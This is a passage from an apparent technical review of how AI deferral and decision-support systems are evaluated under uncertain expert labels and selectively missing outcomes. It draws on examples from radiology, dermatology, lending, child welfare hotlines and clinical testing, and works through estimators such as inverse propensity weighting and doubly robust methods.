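Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two sets of labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from a classifier. The students matched the labels from the images' public repository 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with help, and the classifier matched them 70.0% of the time. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to call healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students matched the new labels 78.4% of the time alone and 80.8% with help, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Answering "diseased" every time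 would have scored 77.8% on those images, because 21 of the 27 had that label.

The classifier had learned from other images in the same repository, so mistakes it shared with the repository's labels may explain part of the drop in its apparent benefit. The new panel reversed five labels, all from healthy to diseased. But removing 23 ambiguous images also changed the test, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The new panel's labels could also be wrong, since its members often disagreed before they met to settle their differences, and their grades were more severe than the repository's. The researchers had also picked the images so that the classifier would be right on exactly 35 of the 50, which fixed its score at 70.0%.

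Ambiguous cases can hide a large difference between model and expert. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the label. One task was to spot medical devices. The table shows how accurately Google's Gemini 3 did this, split by how the five voted.

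| Panel's vote | Images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | Radiologists' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

On the 3–2 images, the model even had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives it found with the share of its positive calls that were right.

The researchers explain the pattern with a coin toss. If three out of five radiologists call an image positive, a sixth has about a 60% chance of doing the same and being scored as correct. On 100 such images, that radiologist would have roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. A dataset full of split votes therefore pushes skilled and unskilled readers towards the same mediocre score. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had almost equal F1 scores overall (0.66 and 0.68), but on images where the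 panel was unanimous, the model scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70. The gap on unanimous images is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about six of those 162 images were positive.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement among the panelists. This makes the comparison more reliable on clear cases, but a deferral rule is most useful on unclear ones, where the panel's vote gives little guidance on whether the model or the expert should decide.

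### When the same experts supply the labels and take the deferred cases

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study a system in which the same experts provide the training labels and receive the deferred cases. Their example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable data. It asks a few employees to judge the first applications, trains a classifier on their answers, gradually gives the classifier more of the work, and sends difficult applications back to the same employees.

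For each kind of case, the deferral rule gives every expert a weight, and the classifier counts as one of the experts. When a case arrives, the system consults one or more experts according to these weights and treats their combined answer, ŷ, as the true label. It then updates the weights:

new weight = old weight + reward, if the expert's answer equals ŷ

new weight = old weight − penalty, if the expert's answer differs from ŷ

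Because this update uses ŷ instead of true labels, it moves cases towards the experts who agree with whoever is already deciding, rather than towards those who get the cases right.

Suppose 80% of the experts are biased against group A and the other 20% against group B. Each is always right about the group they treat fairly and guesses at random about the other. If the system begins by picking one expert at random, its accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% for group B and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% for group A. Keswani and colleagues prove that training does not reduce the expected gap. The chosen expert's answer becomes the label, so that expert always matches it and gains weight while the others lose it. On a group A case, the system picks a fair expert 20% of the time, which raises its accuracy on the group. It picks a biased expert 80% of the time, but each of those picks lowers its accuracy by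 only a quarter as much, so the two effects cancel on average.

This is an average over many possible runs. Within a single run, an expert who happens to be picked early gains weight, so they get picked more often and gain more weight, however inaccurate they are.

The proof covers a system that consults one expert at a time. If 100 such experts all voted on a group A case, and the 80 biased ones guessed independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But people who share a prejudice are unlikely to guess independently, and if all 80 made the same mistake, they would outvote the 20 fair experts who were right.

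The proposed remedy is to set the starting weights using outside information about which experts suit which cases. A platform could favour moderators who write in the dialect of the post, or label a small set of posts by hand and check which moderators get them right. If a biased expert then starts with a tenth of a fair expert's weight, starting accuracy in the example rises to 99% for group B and 86% for group A. Training then continues as before, with better labels.

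Keswani and colleagues tested the idea on simulated experts because they found no public dataset for testing it on real ones. In one simulation, each of two experts was always right about one kind of case and right 20% of the time about the other. Starting weights of 0.6 for the better expert and 0.4 for the worse one led to 92% accuracy in one run, compared with about 60% for equal weights.

Even a weak initial hint about which experts are accurate can be enough, but it has to be correct. The researchers' proof that training can discover an overlooked accurate expert requires, among other things, that accurate experts already hold more than half of the starting weight for that kind of case. The pipeline's own records cannot confirm this, because they contain only the experts' answers. A few trusted labels from outside the pipeline could confirm it, but the pipeline would then no longer be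 closed.

### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

When several raters label each case, an analyst can use their disagreements to estimate how accurate each rater is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979. The analyst starts with a provisional label for each case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against those labels. The analyst then recalculates the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

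The agreement formula shows why this can work. For two raters with accuracies a and b, it rearranges to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the raters do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%.

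The equations hold only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose all three are right 70% of the time, but raters 1 and 2 trained together and always give the same answer. Each agrees with rater 3 on 58% of cases, so the equations give raters 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and rater 3 an accuracy of 58%. A model entered as an extra rater would cause a similar distortion if it had learned from one of the others.

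Estimates of how often an AI agrees with experts can vary widely with the analyst's assumptions, and this dependence is rarely obvious. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, took one AI system's decisions on 1,144 possible cell nuclei and estimated how often a new, equally qualified reader would agree with them. The AI agreed with the five actual readers about 55% of the time. The estimate for a new reader ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on the structure of the statistical model.

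One comparison was much more stable. The readers had labelled the nuclei both with and without suggestions from a different algorithm, and the estimated difference in their agreement with the AI stayed close to zero in most analyses. This is weak evidence that differences are generally safer to rely on than levels, because it comes from only five slides and the knee X-rays show that differences can change too.

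### Scoring raters against their peers

A simpler correction is to leave the rater being scored out of the panel. In the three-rater example, an analyst could score each member against one of the other two, chosen at random, and an outside model against a random member. If the members and the model were equally accurate, they would all get the same score, 58%, though this is well below their true accuracy of 70%.

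*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) compares each radiologist with a reference based on the opinions of at least six colleagues. It keeps that reference the same whether the radiologist worked with or without AI. The labels supplied with the data could differ between the two conditions, so using them would have mixed up changes in the reference with changes in the radiologist.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, used the same approach to compare AI models with doctors. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses for every case. The researchers held out one dermatologist at a time and scored that dermatologist and three inexpensive AI models against the other two dermatologists' diagnoses, allowing each the same number of guesses.

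The result depended on what counted as a match. At least one of the dermatologist's diagnoses appeared on a colleague's list 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the best model. When the top guess had to match the colleagues' joint first choice, the dermatologist scored 28.6% and the model 29.1%. With only 78 cases, chance could easily account for the six-point gap.

Peer scoring removes the advantage of voting on the label, but it doesn't correct mistakes that experts share. If most dermatologists hold the same misconception, peer scoring penalizes a doctor who recognizes the error and rewards a model that has learned it.

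### Carrying the uncertainty through to the score

All the scores so far compare an answer with a fixed label or a fixed list. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead keep many possible labels for each case. In their data, several dermatologists looked at photographs of a skin condition and ranked the likely diagnoses, out of 419 possibilities. A statistical model converts each set of rankings into 1,000 plausible versions of the truth, each of which assigns a probability to every diagnosis. The evaluator treats the most probable diagnosis in each version as the label and scores the classifier against all of them:

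adjusted accuracy = average over cases of the share of versions whose top diagnosis is among the classifier's answers

For one skin growth, the rankings of six dermatologists put hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, close to melanoma. One classifier offered three diagnoses that included hemangioma but not melanoma. It scored 0.70 under one statistical model and 0.52 under another. A second classifier included both diagnoses and scored 1 and 0.99 under the same two models. If the evaluator had fixed the label as hemangioma, both classifiers would have scored 1, even though the first left out a possible cancer.

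The top diagnosis was noticeably uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. A classifier's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 points between the most and least favourable versions of the true labels. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when the researchers compared each one's full set of top diagnoses with the dermatologists' set, instead of checking only for the most probable one. Deferral systems often differ by a few points, so a ranking based on one fixed set of expert labels can easily depend on which plausible labels the evaluator used.

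The analyst has to choose how much to trust the dermatologists. The data do not determine this, so Stutz and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their method also treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent, so if all six make the same mistake, it assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

### Outcomes that are both missing and mismeasured

Records can have both missing and wrong outcomes, as when experts' opinions are used in place of recovery outcomes that nobody could observe after a cardiac arrest. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows why an analyst should not correct one fault and ignore the other.

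One study reanalysed a well-known case in which an algorithm helped choose patients for a care programme and used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those without high need and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, probably because the programme supervises patients closely, which raises their costs whatever their need. The error in the recorded outcome thus depends on the action taken, and a single error rate for everyone would be wrong for both groups.

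For patients with the same recorded features and the same action, let p be the true chance of the outcome and q the chance that the records show it. Let α be the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. Then:

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p), so p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

If α and β both equal 1 − r, this is the agreement formula again, with p in place of a. Suppose doctors miss 40% of heart attacks and diagnose a heart attack in 5% of the patients who didn't have one. A recorded rate of 16% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.16 − 0.05)/0.55 = 20%. Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into model training and also reweight the recorded cases so that the people who received a given action resemble the whole population.

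The analyst needs α and β for each action, and can get them from outside knowledge. If some kind of patient cannot have the condition, any positive records for such patients are false, and their frequency is α. If another kind of patient certainly has the condition, the frequency of negative records for those patients is β. A reliable figure for how common the condition is overall can replace knowledge of either group.

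The researchers tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases, with five combinations of error rates. A model trained on the true outcomes under the relevant action reached 77% accuracy, and the full correction reached 73% to 75% when given the correct error rates. A model trained on true outcomes that ignored which action each person had received reached about 61%. A model that accounted for the action but ignored the measurement error ranged from 51% to 75%.

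When the method estimated the error rates itself, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%, even though the simulation satisfied the assumptions behind the estimates. When the false positive and false negative rates were equal, ignoring the measurement error gave 75% accuracy, slightly better than the full correction, because equal error rates do not change which cases have a probability above 50%.

Correcting the labels this way requires the error rates to be the same for every kind of case that received a given action. That is doubtful when the labels are expert opinions, since experts make more mistakes on hard cases. Evaluating a deferral system also requires ignorability and overlap. Ignorability fails for the loan officer who reads an unrecorded sign, so correcting the labels would leave the larger error in place.

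## Reweighting past decisions when the experts' reasons are recorded

Suppose the bank had recorded the sign its loan officer relied on, so that every file showed whether the applicant was low-risk or high-risk. In the example of 1,000 applications, 45 of the 450 approved low-risk applicants defaulted, as did 40 of the 50 approved high-risk applicants. If the officer had no other private reasons, ignorability now holds, and the bank can estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

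Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule produced. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how companies that recommend content use it to compare candidate systems on old logs before any user sees them. The rule that produced the data is the logging policy (here, the officer), and the rule under evaluation is the target policy (here, a model that approves everyone).

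### Three estimators

The simplest approach, called the direct method, is to model the outcome. The bank estimates a default rate for each kind of applicant from the approved ones and applies it to all applicants of that kind. Ten percent of 500 plus 80% of 500 is 450 defaults, which gives the true rate of 45%. The method needs accurate predictions for every kind of applicant, including the kinds the officer rarely approved.

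Inverse propensity weighting, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, needs no model of why people default. It needs the propensities instead:

estimated default rate = (1/n) × sum over approved applicants of [ 1 if the applicant defaulted, otherwise 0 ] / (propensity of approval)

The officer approved 90% of low-risk applicants and 10% of high-risk ones, so each approved low-risk applicant counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 applicants, and each approved high-risk applicant counts as 1/0.1, or 10. The 45 low-risk defaults become 50, the 40 high-risk defaults become 400, and the total is again 450 out of 1,000. A bank has to estimate its officer's propensities from the records, whereas a website's are known exactly if it picks articles at random with set probabilities.

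The drawback of reweighting is higher variance. The 50 approved high-risk applicants now represent 500, so one more default among them raises the estimate by one percentage point. The standard error is about 2.9 points, compared with 1.6 if the officer had approved 500 applicants at random and 1.1 if the bank had lent to everyone. If the officer had approved only five high-risk applicants, each would represent 100, and the standard error would be about 9 points.

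Analysts often limit the variance by setting a floor on the propensities, which caps the weights. *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020) notes that the estimate is unbiased only without the floor. In the loan example, if the weights were capped at 5, the 40 high-risk defaults would count as 200 instead of 400, and the estimated default rate would be 25%.

The doubly robust estimator, which Choe and colleagues used for classifiers that decline cases, combines the other two by using the outcome model's weighted errors to correct its predictions. Suppose the bank's outcome model omits the sign and predicts a 17% default rate for all applicants. It predicts 76.5 defaults among the low-risk approvals, which is 31.5 too many, and a weight of 1/0.9 raises that excess to 35. It predicts 8.5 defaults among the high-risk approvals, which is 31.5 too few, and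 a weight of 10 raises that shortfall to 315. The net correction adds 280 defaults per 1,000 applicants, which raises the estimated default rate from 17% to 45%.

The table shows the doubly robust estimate of the default rate when one or both parts ignore the sign.

| | Weights use the sign | Weights ignore the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model uses the sign | 45% | 45% |
| Outcome model ignores the sign | 45% | 17% |

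The method needs only one of its two parts to be accurate, which is why *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) recommends it. An earlier paper, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), concluded that the method "virtually always improves" on weighting alone. The method does not protect against error when both parts leave out the same fact, as in the bottom right cell.

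All three estimators require ignorability and overlap. In statistical terms, the outcomes must be "missing at random" given the recorded features. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of the older missing-data problem.

When the sign is recorded, the bank can also estimate how many refusals were right and so recover the officer's true accuracy of 78%. But the model can now use the sign too. It would be right on 85% of applications if it approved the low-risk group and refused the high-risk group, and deferring to the officer would lower the team's accuracy.

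More generally, under ignorability, an expert's average result on cases with features x is an average of what each possible action would achieve on those cases, weighted by how often the expert chooses it. That average can't exceed the result of the best action, so a model that found the best action for every x would do at least as well as the expert at every x. When the records contain all of the experts' reasons, deferral therefore helps only to the extent that the model falls short of that ideal, because it is too simple or has too little data.

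### Training a deferral system on logged decisions

Gao and colleagues built their deferral method for this situation. They choose the model and the deferral rule to maximise:

total reward = sum over past cases of [ g(x) × (r − C) + (1 − g(x)) × (π(a|x) / p(a|x)) × r ]

Here a is the action the expert took, r is the recorded reward and C is the cost of the expert's time. g(x) is the probability that the deferral rule sends the case to the expert, π(a|x) is the probability that the model would take action a, and p(a|x) is the expert's estimated propensity to take it.

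The expert's part needs no weights because the logs record the expert's own decisions. If experts decide as they did before, their logged rewards show the reward that deferring such cases would bring. The model's part needs weights because the model would often choose differently, and the logs contain the result of its choice only where the expert made the same one.

Suppose a doctor has treated 100 patients with identical records. The doctor gave drug A to 80 of them, of whom 48 recovered, and drug B to the other 20, of whom 15 recovered. Deferring such patients to the doctor yields 63 recoveries per hundred. The estimate for a model that always chooses drug B is 15/0.2, or 75 recoveries per hundred, so the deferral rule should leave these patients to the model. The model's estimate is based on the 20 patients who received drug B, while the doctor's is based on all 100.

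Any hidden reasons the doctor had would distort only the model's estimate of 75, which is correct only if the patients who received drug B were otherwise like the rest. The 63 recoveries were observed, so that count is accurate whatever the doctor knew.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) evaluates treatment policies with the same split. It assumes that the historical treatment and outcome would recur where the policy defers, and uses standard estimators elsewhere. It also recommends checking which kinds of patients the policy tends to defer.

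Gao and colleagues compared two-stage training, which fits the model to all past cases and then fits a deferral rule around it, with joint training, which fits both at once. Joint training lets the model fit poorly on cases that will go to the expert. In their example, the model can only separate cases with a straight line, but the true boundary is curved. When the model is trained alone, its line fits poorly overall, and the rule may then send every case to the costly expert. When the two are trained jointly, the rule sends one region to the expert, and the line has to fit only the rest.

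They also extended the method to choose among named experts, so the expert's part needs weights too. The records cover Dr. Jones's performance only on her own patients, but the rule has to predict how she would do on her colleagues' patients. If a hospital assigns patients to three doctors at random, each patient counts three times towards the estimate for the doctor who saw them. If the hospital sends harder cases to senior doctors for reasons missing from the file, the senior doctors will look worse than they are.

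### Tests on records with hidden labels

The researchers tested the method on fully labelled datasets after hiding most of the labels. For each training case, a real or simulated expert picked one label, and the log recorded only whether that label was correct. They then used the full labels to score the finished system on new cases.

The table gives total reward on the test cases, with one point for each correct decision, minus the cost of any expert decisions.

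| Data and cost per expert decision | Experts alone | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint, named experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene images, simulated experts, 0.3 | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 | 408.3 |
| Images, 18 real workers, 0.3 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Sentences, 5 real workers, 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| Sentences, 5 real workers, 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
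| Sentences, 5 real workers, 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

In the sentence task, workers judged whether passages from biomedical journals dealt with science. Raising the cost by 0.1 lowers the workers' total by 30, so the test set must contain 300 sentences. When workers cost nothing, the workers alone and the jointly trained team were each right on 83% of the sentences, and the model on 77%. Choosing among named workers raised the team's accuracy to 90%, as the system learned to avoid the weakest worker, who was right on 64%. However, the best worker was right on 93%, so sending every sentence to that person would probably have worked better. The researchers didn't include this comparison, though in practice one person could rarely take every case.

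Two-stage training did poorly on the sentences, scoring about the same as the model alone even when the workers were free and better than the model. One possible reason is that the rule relied on the model's results on its own training records, which make the model look better than it is, while the workers' recorded rewards are not inflated in this way.

The simulated experts in the first row were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, whatever the features of the case. Their decisions could therefore contain information about the correct answer that the features did not, which, strictly speaking, violates the method's ignorability assumption. This could bias training in the model's favour, but it doesn't affect the final scores, which use the full labels.

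The team's advantage shrank as the model got stronger. On the image data, a network with two hidden units scored 66.5 alone and 79.2 in a jointly trained team, a gain of 12.7. A network with eight hidden units scored 77.7 alone and 86.4 in a team, a gain of 8.7. The advantage of joint training over two-stage training also fell, from 2.1 to 0.1. Both results fit the argument that, under ignorability, deferral makes up for the model's weaknesses. But the networks were tiny, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a team would gain with a modern model.

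Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) kept the same objective in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* and addressed some of its weaknesses. One is its reliance on overlap. If experts never took a particular action on some kind of case, the weighted estimate in effect counts that action's reward as zero.

The method is also weak when the cases themselves change. The researchers trained a system on handwritten digits and then gave it digits from street photographs. With an expert cost of 0.05, the jointly trained team earned 19,912, less than half of the 43,066 that simulated experts earned alone. The researchers then added a detector that sends unfamiliar cases to people and tuned it on a small sample from the new setting. With the detector, the system sent every case to the experts and matched their score. Weighting by propensities corrects for which actions past experts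 chose, but it can't show how a model will do on kinds of cases that are missing from the records.

### When a refusal has no recorded reward

The objective needs a reward r for every past decision. Some records also show how the alternatives would have turned out. When a patient has a urinary tract infection, a laboratory tests whether the bacteria resist each of several antibiotics, including ones the doctor did not prescribe. The results arrive days after the doctor has to choose, but an analyst can later look up how any tested drug would have done. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used such records to train treatment policies, including some that defer to doctors, without weighting.

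Loan records are less complete, because a refused application has no recorded reward if the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The bank therefore cannot calculate the officer's part of the objective directly from the logs, let alone weight the model's part.

If the bank only wants to compare systems, it can get around this by changing the scoring. It can score a repaid loan as +1, a default as −1 and a refusal as 0, so that every line has a reward. For an applicant with default risk p, approval is right with probability 1 − p and refusal with probability p, so approving instead of refusing changes expected accuracy by 1 − 2p. It changes the expected score by the same amount.

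In the running example, the officer scores 415 − 85 = 330, and a model that approves everyone would score 550 − 450 = 100. The difference of 230 per 1,000 applications is 23 percentage points, which equals the true gap between the officer's accuracy of 78% and the model's 55%. If a default costs more than a lost customer, the bank can change the +1 and −1 to reflect those costs.

To turn these scores into accuracies, the bank must estimate the share of all applicants who would default and add it to each score (33% + 45% = 78% for the officer). The model's score still depends on ignorability and overlap.

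### Risk scores for child welfare calls

In child welfare, every case has a later outcome, but the decision may have changed it. Hotline workers decide whether to investigate a family after a call about possible abuse, and a successful investigation can prevent the harm that a risk score is meant to predict. The workers need to know the risk if nobody investigates, but a model trained on what happened to all families may score those who benefited most from an investigation as low-risk.

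Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied this problem with more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome was another call about the family within six months. One model learned from all calls, and a second, "counterfactual" model learned only from calls that workers had not investigated. The researchers then compared the two models in three ways:

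| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Against what happened after all calls | The model trained on all calls is better |
| Only on calls without an investigation | The two models are about equal |
| Doubly robust estimate for all calls, as if nobody had investigated | The counterfactual model is better |

In simulated data, where the researchers knew the truth, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to it. They could not check the real calls this way, so they used later decisions by social workers, who place some children outside the home when they judge the danger to be serious. If each model had picked half of all calls for investigation, the counterfactual model would have caught 73% of the calls that ended in placement, and the other model about half. This supports the doubly robust result, although the check uses experts' decisions as evidence of risk.

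The researchers consider ignorability reasonable here because the data include most of the information the workers use. Each call has more than 1,000 features, including the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. Recording such ratings is one way to get an expert's impressions into the data, although a rating can't capture everything the worker heard on the phone.

### Clinical models and selective testing

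Hospitals often evaluate a model only on patients who had the relevant test. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates a model that is right on 75% of all patients. The model's measured accuracy was 63% when doctors mostly tested patients whose result was hard to predict, and 85% when they mostly tested easy cases. Inverse propensity weighting brought both figures back to 75%.

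Weighting also worked when testing depended directly on whether the patient had the disease, but only because the simulation supplied the true probabilities. A hospital couldn't estimate them from its records, because it doesn't know which untested patients were sick.

A model can also cause its own labels to go missing. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three common blood tests, so that an alert could advise doctors not to order a test with a predictable result. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital never gets results for the cases that are easiest to predict. The remaining cases are harder, so the model appears to get worse even if it works as intended. In simulations with Stanford patient records, the model's AUROC appeared up to 20% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to scrap a useful tool.

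The researchers propose withholding a small share of alerts at random, say 5%, and counting each of those cases 20 times. Doctors sometimes order a test despite an alert, but the researchers discard those results because the reasons may be unrecorded. The labeled easy cases are then chosen at random, so the propensities are known and the analyst doesn't have to assume ignorability. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUROC on average. Withholding alerts leads to some unnecessary blood tests, but the estimate gets noisier as the share withheld falls.

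Some researchers avoid missing labels by recording every untested patient as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. But this makes every decision not to test look correct. Similarly, counting every refused loan applicant as a default would raise the loan officer's measured accuracy from 78% to 91.5%.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how this practice affects groups that doctors test at different rates. If two groups have the same features and the same risks, the model treats them alike, so the missed cases reduce its accuracy equally for both. In simulations where one group was at higher risk, testing that group too little created large gaps in accuracy. Testing the lower-risk group too little created a gap in AUROC of at most 0.01, because that group had fewer cases to miss.

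In MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues caution that this does not prove Black patients were undertested, because proving that would require comparing patients with equal risk.

### When the model sees less than the doctor

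In the ECG study by Schubert and colleagues, doctors had information about each patient that the models lacked. The worst-performing model was trained to detect unstable angina, a threatened heart attack that can leave the ECG normal. Among untested patients, its AUROC was 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

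The team used a simulation to find out whether weighting could fix such a reversal. In it, 70% of the disease was invisible on the ECG, but an outside warning sign appeared in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors tested 90% of the patients with the sign. Of those without it, they tested only 5% at the most reassuring ECG and more as the ECG looked worse. The researchers trained models on the tested patients and measured AUROC among the untested:

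| Training method | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG and the warning sign | 0.638 |
| No weighting, trained only on disease visible on the ECG | 0.638 |

Weights based on the ECG alone made no difference because they give all tested patients with the same ECG the same weight, so hidden disease remains as over-represented among them as before. Weights that also include the warning sign change that mix. To make tested patients resemble untested ones, the researchers weighted each tested patient by the odds of not being tested. At the most reassuring ECG, a tested patient without the sign gets a weight of 0.95/0.05, or 19, and one with the sign gets 0.10/0.90, or about 0.1.

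The warning sign affected only the weights and was never an input to the model, either in training or in use. A hospital could therefore correct a model that uses only ECGs if it recorded the symptoms and blood results that led doctors to order the test. However, the hospital would have to estimate the testing probabilities, which were known exactly in the simulation.

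## Using expert agreement and expert judgment in place of missing outcomes

Inverse propensity weighting cannot recover outcomes for types of applicants that a bank has always refused, such as those with a recent bankruptcy. An outcome model would have to extrapolate from applicants without one.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that agreement among experts is informative. Experts sometimes agree because of the law, as in New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. But they often agree because the case is easy, and their shared decision may then be a good guess at the unobserved outcome.

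### Turning shared decisions into labels

The analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decision from the recorded features. Selective labels do not affect this step, because the records contain a decision for every case. The analyst then finds the cases where the predicted chance of the decision that reveals the outcome is below, say, 5%, and uses the experts' decision as the label. For example, a bank that almost never lends to bankrupt applicants would label them as defaulters. Finally, the analyst trains an outcome model on these cases and the ones with known outcomes. Weighting can correct the remaining imbalance if ignorability holds.

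Treating a decision as an outcome is safe only if experts turn away only cases whose outcome they are nearly sure of. Suppose every loan officer refuses applicants with a default risk above 20%, because such loans lose money. Applicants with a 30% risk then get no loans, and the method labels them all as defaulters, although 70% would have repaid. It also overstates the officers' accuracy on these applicants as 100%, when it is really 30%. The method is better suited to decisions about ordering a cheap blood test, which doctors skip only when they see almost no chance of disease.

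The three researchers tried the method on calls to the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, using the first call about each of 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days, which was recorded only if workers investigated the call. The added labels did not change overall performance, probably because few calls were almost certain to go uninvestigated.

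To study a larger gap in the records, the researchers altered the data so that every call whose predicted chance of investigation was 90% or less counted as uninvestigated and free of risk. A model trained only on the remaining calls did badly on the altered ones, and this failure was visible only when the test included the added labels. Those labels were correct by construction, so the experiment shows the harm a gap can do, but not that real workers are right when they agree.

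### One worker per call, and an outcome that is too narrow

The hotline records contain only one worker's decision per call, and workers on different shifts get different calls. If one worker handles nearly all calls of some kind and never investigates them, a model can predict that decision with high confidence even though no colleague has agreed with it. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They infer agreement only if the model assigns the decision a probability of at least 95% and the prediction does not depend on one or a few workers.

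They also use agreement to replace some outcomes that the records do contain. Placement outside the home is a narrow measure of danger, since many children at risk can stay with their families if the family gets help. The new rule is:

training label = the experts' shared decision, where they appear to agree; the recorded outcome, everywhere else

The researchers tested this on 46,544 hotline calls, looking at the quarter of investigated calls each model ranked riskiest. Besides placement, they checked whether a social worker substantiated the allegations and whether the agency offered services to the family, neither of which was used to train the models. A model trained on workers' decisions identified more cases with these two outcomes than a model trained on placement, but it was much worse at predicting placement. The model trained on combined labels did considerably better than the placement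 model on the two additional outcomes and about as well on placement.

This is good evidence that workers' agreement captures risks that placement misses. We can learn little from it about failures of overlap, because all three outcomes exist only for investigated calls. Substantiation and services are also partly judgments by agency staff, who may share the hotline workers' views.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a deferral version, which sends the cases where experts agree to the experts and trains the model on the rest. They tested only a system that copies the experts' predicted decision in those cases, because they expected the deferral version to perform almost identically. When experts agree this reliably, their decisions add little beyond what the recorded features already predict.

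This makes it easier to compare a model with the experts. If a model refuses every bankrupt applicant, as the officers do, the model and the officers have the same accuracy on that group, whether or not those applicants would have repaid. The missing outcomes affect the comparison only where the model and the experts would decide differently.

### When experts share a bias

Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice or a mistaken belief. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that decision records cannot distinguish this from knowledge, but point out that a bias enters the labels only if it makes the decision almost certain. They tested this with several kinds of bias against women, in simulations of 20 experts deciding which emergency patients need priority. The table shows each model's AUROC for identifying patients who truly needed priority.

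| Simulated bias | Recorded outcomes only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts deny it to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and denies it to all of them | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts deny it to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method withstood the first three biases but failed badly on the fourth. In these simulations, the records showed whether each patient was later hospitalised, so a model that ignored the experts could still learn about women's needs. If the experts' refusals had also hidden the outcomes, that model would have had no data on women.

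The researchers suggest checking, as a warning sign, how much the experts' labels change the gap between groups' selection rates. The gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points in the fourth simulation and by 10 to 21 points in the others, so a moderate change is hard to interpret. In the hotline data, the share of top-ranked calls that involved a Black child was 48.8% with placement labels and 50.0% with combined labels. This suggests that the new labels added little racial disparity, but the comparison can't reveal a bias that placement and hotline decisions share.

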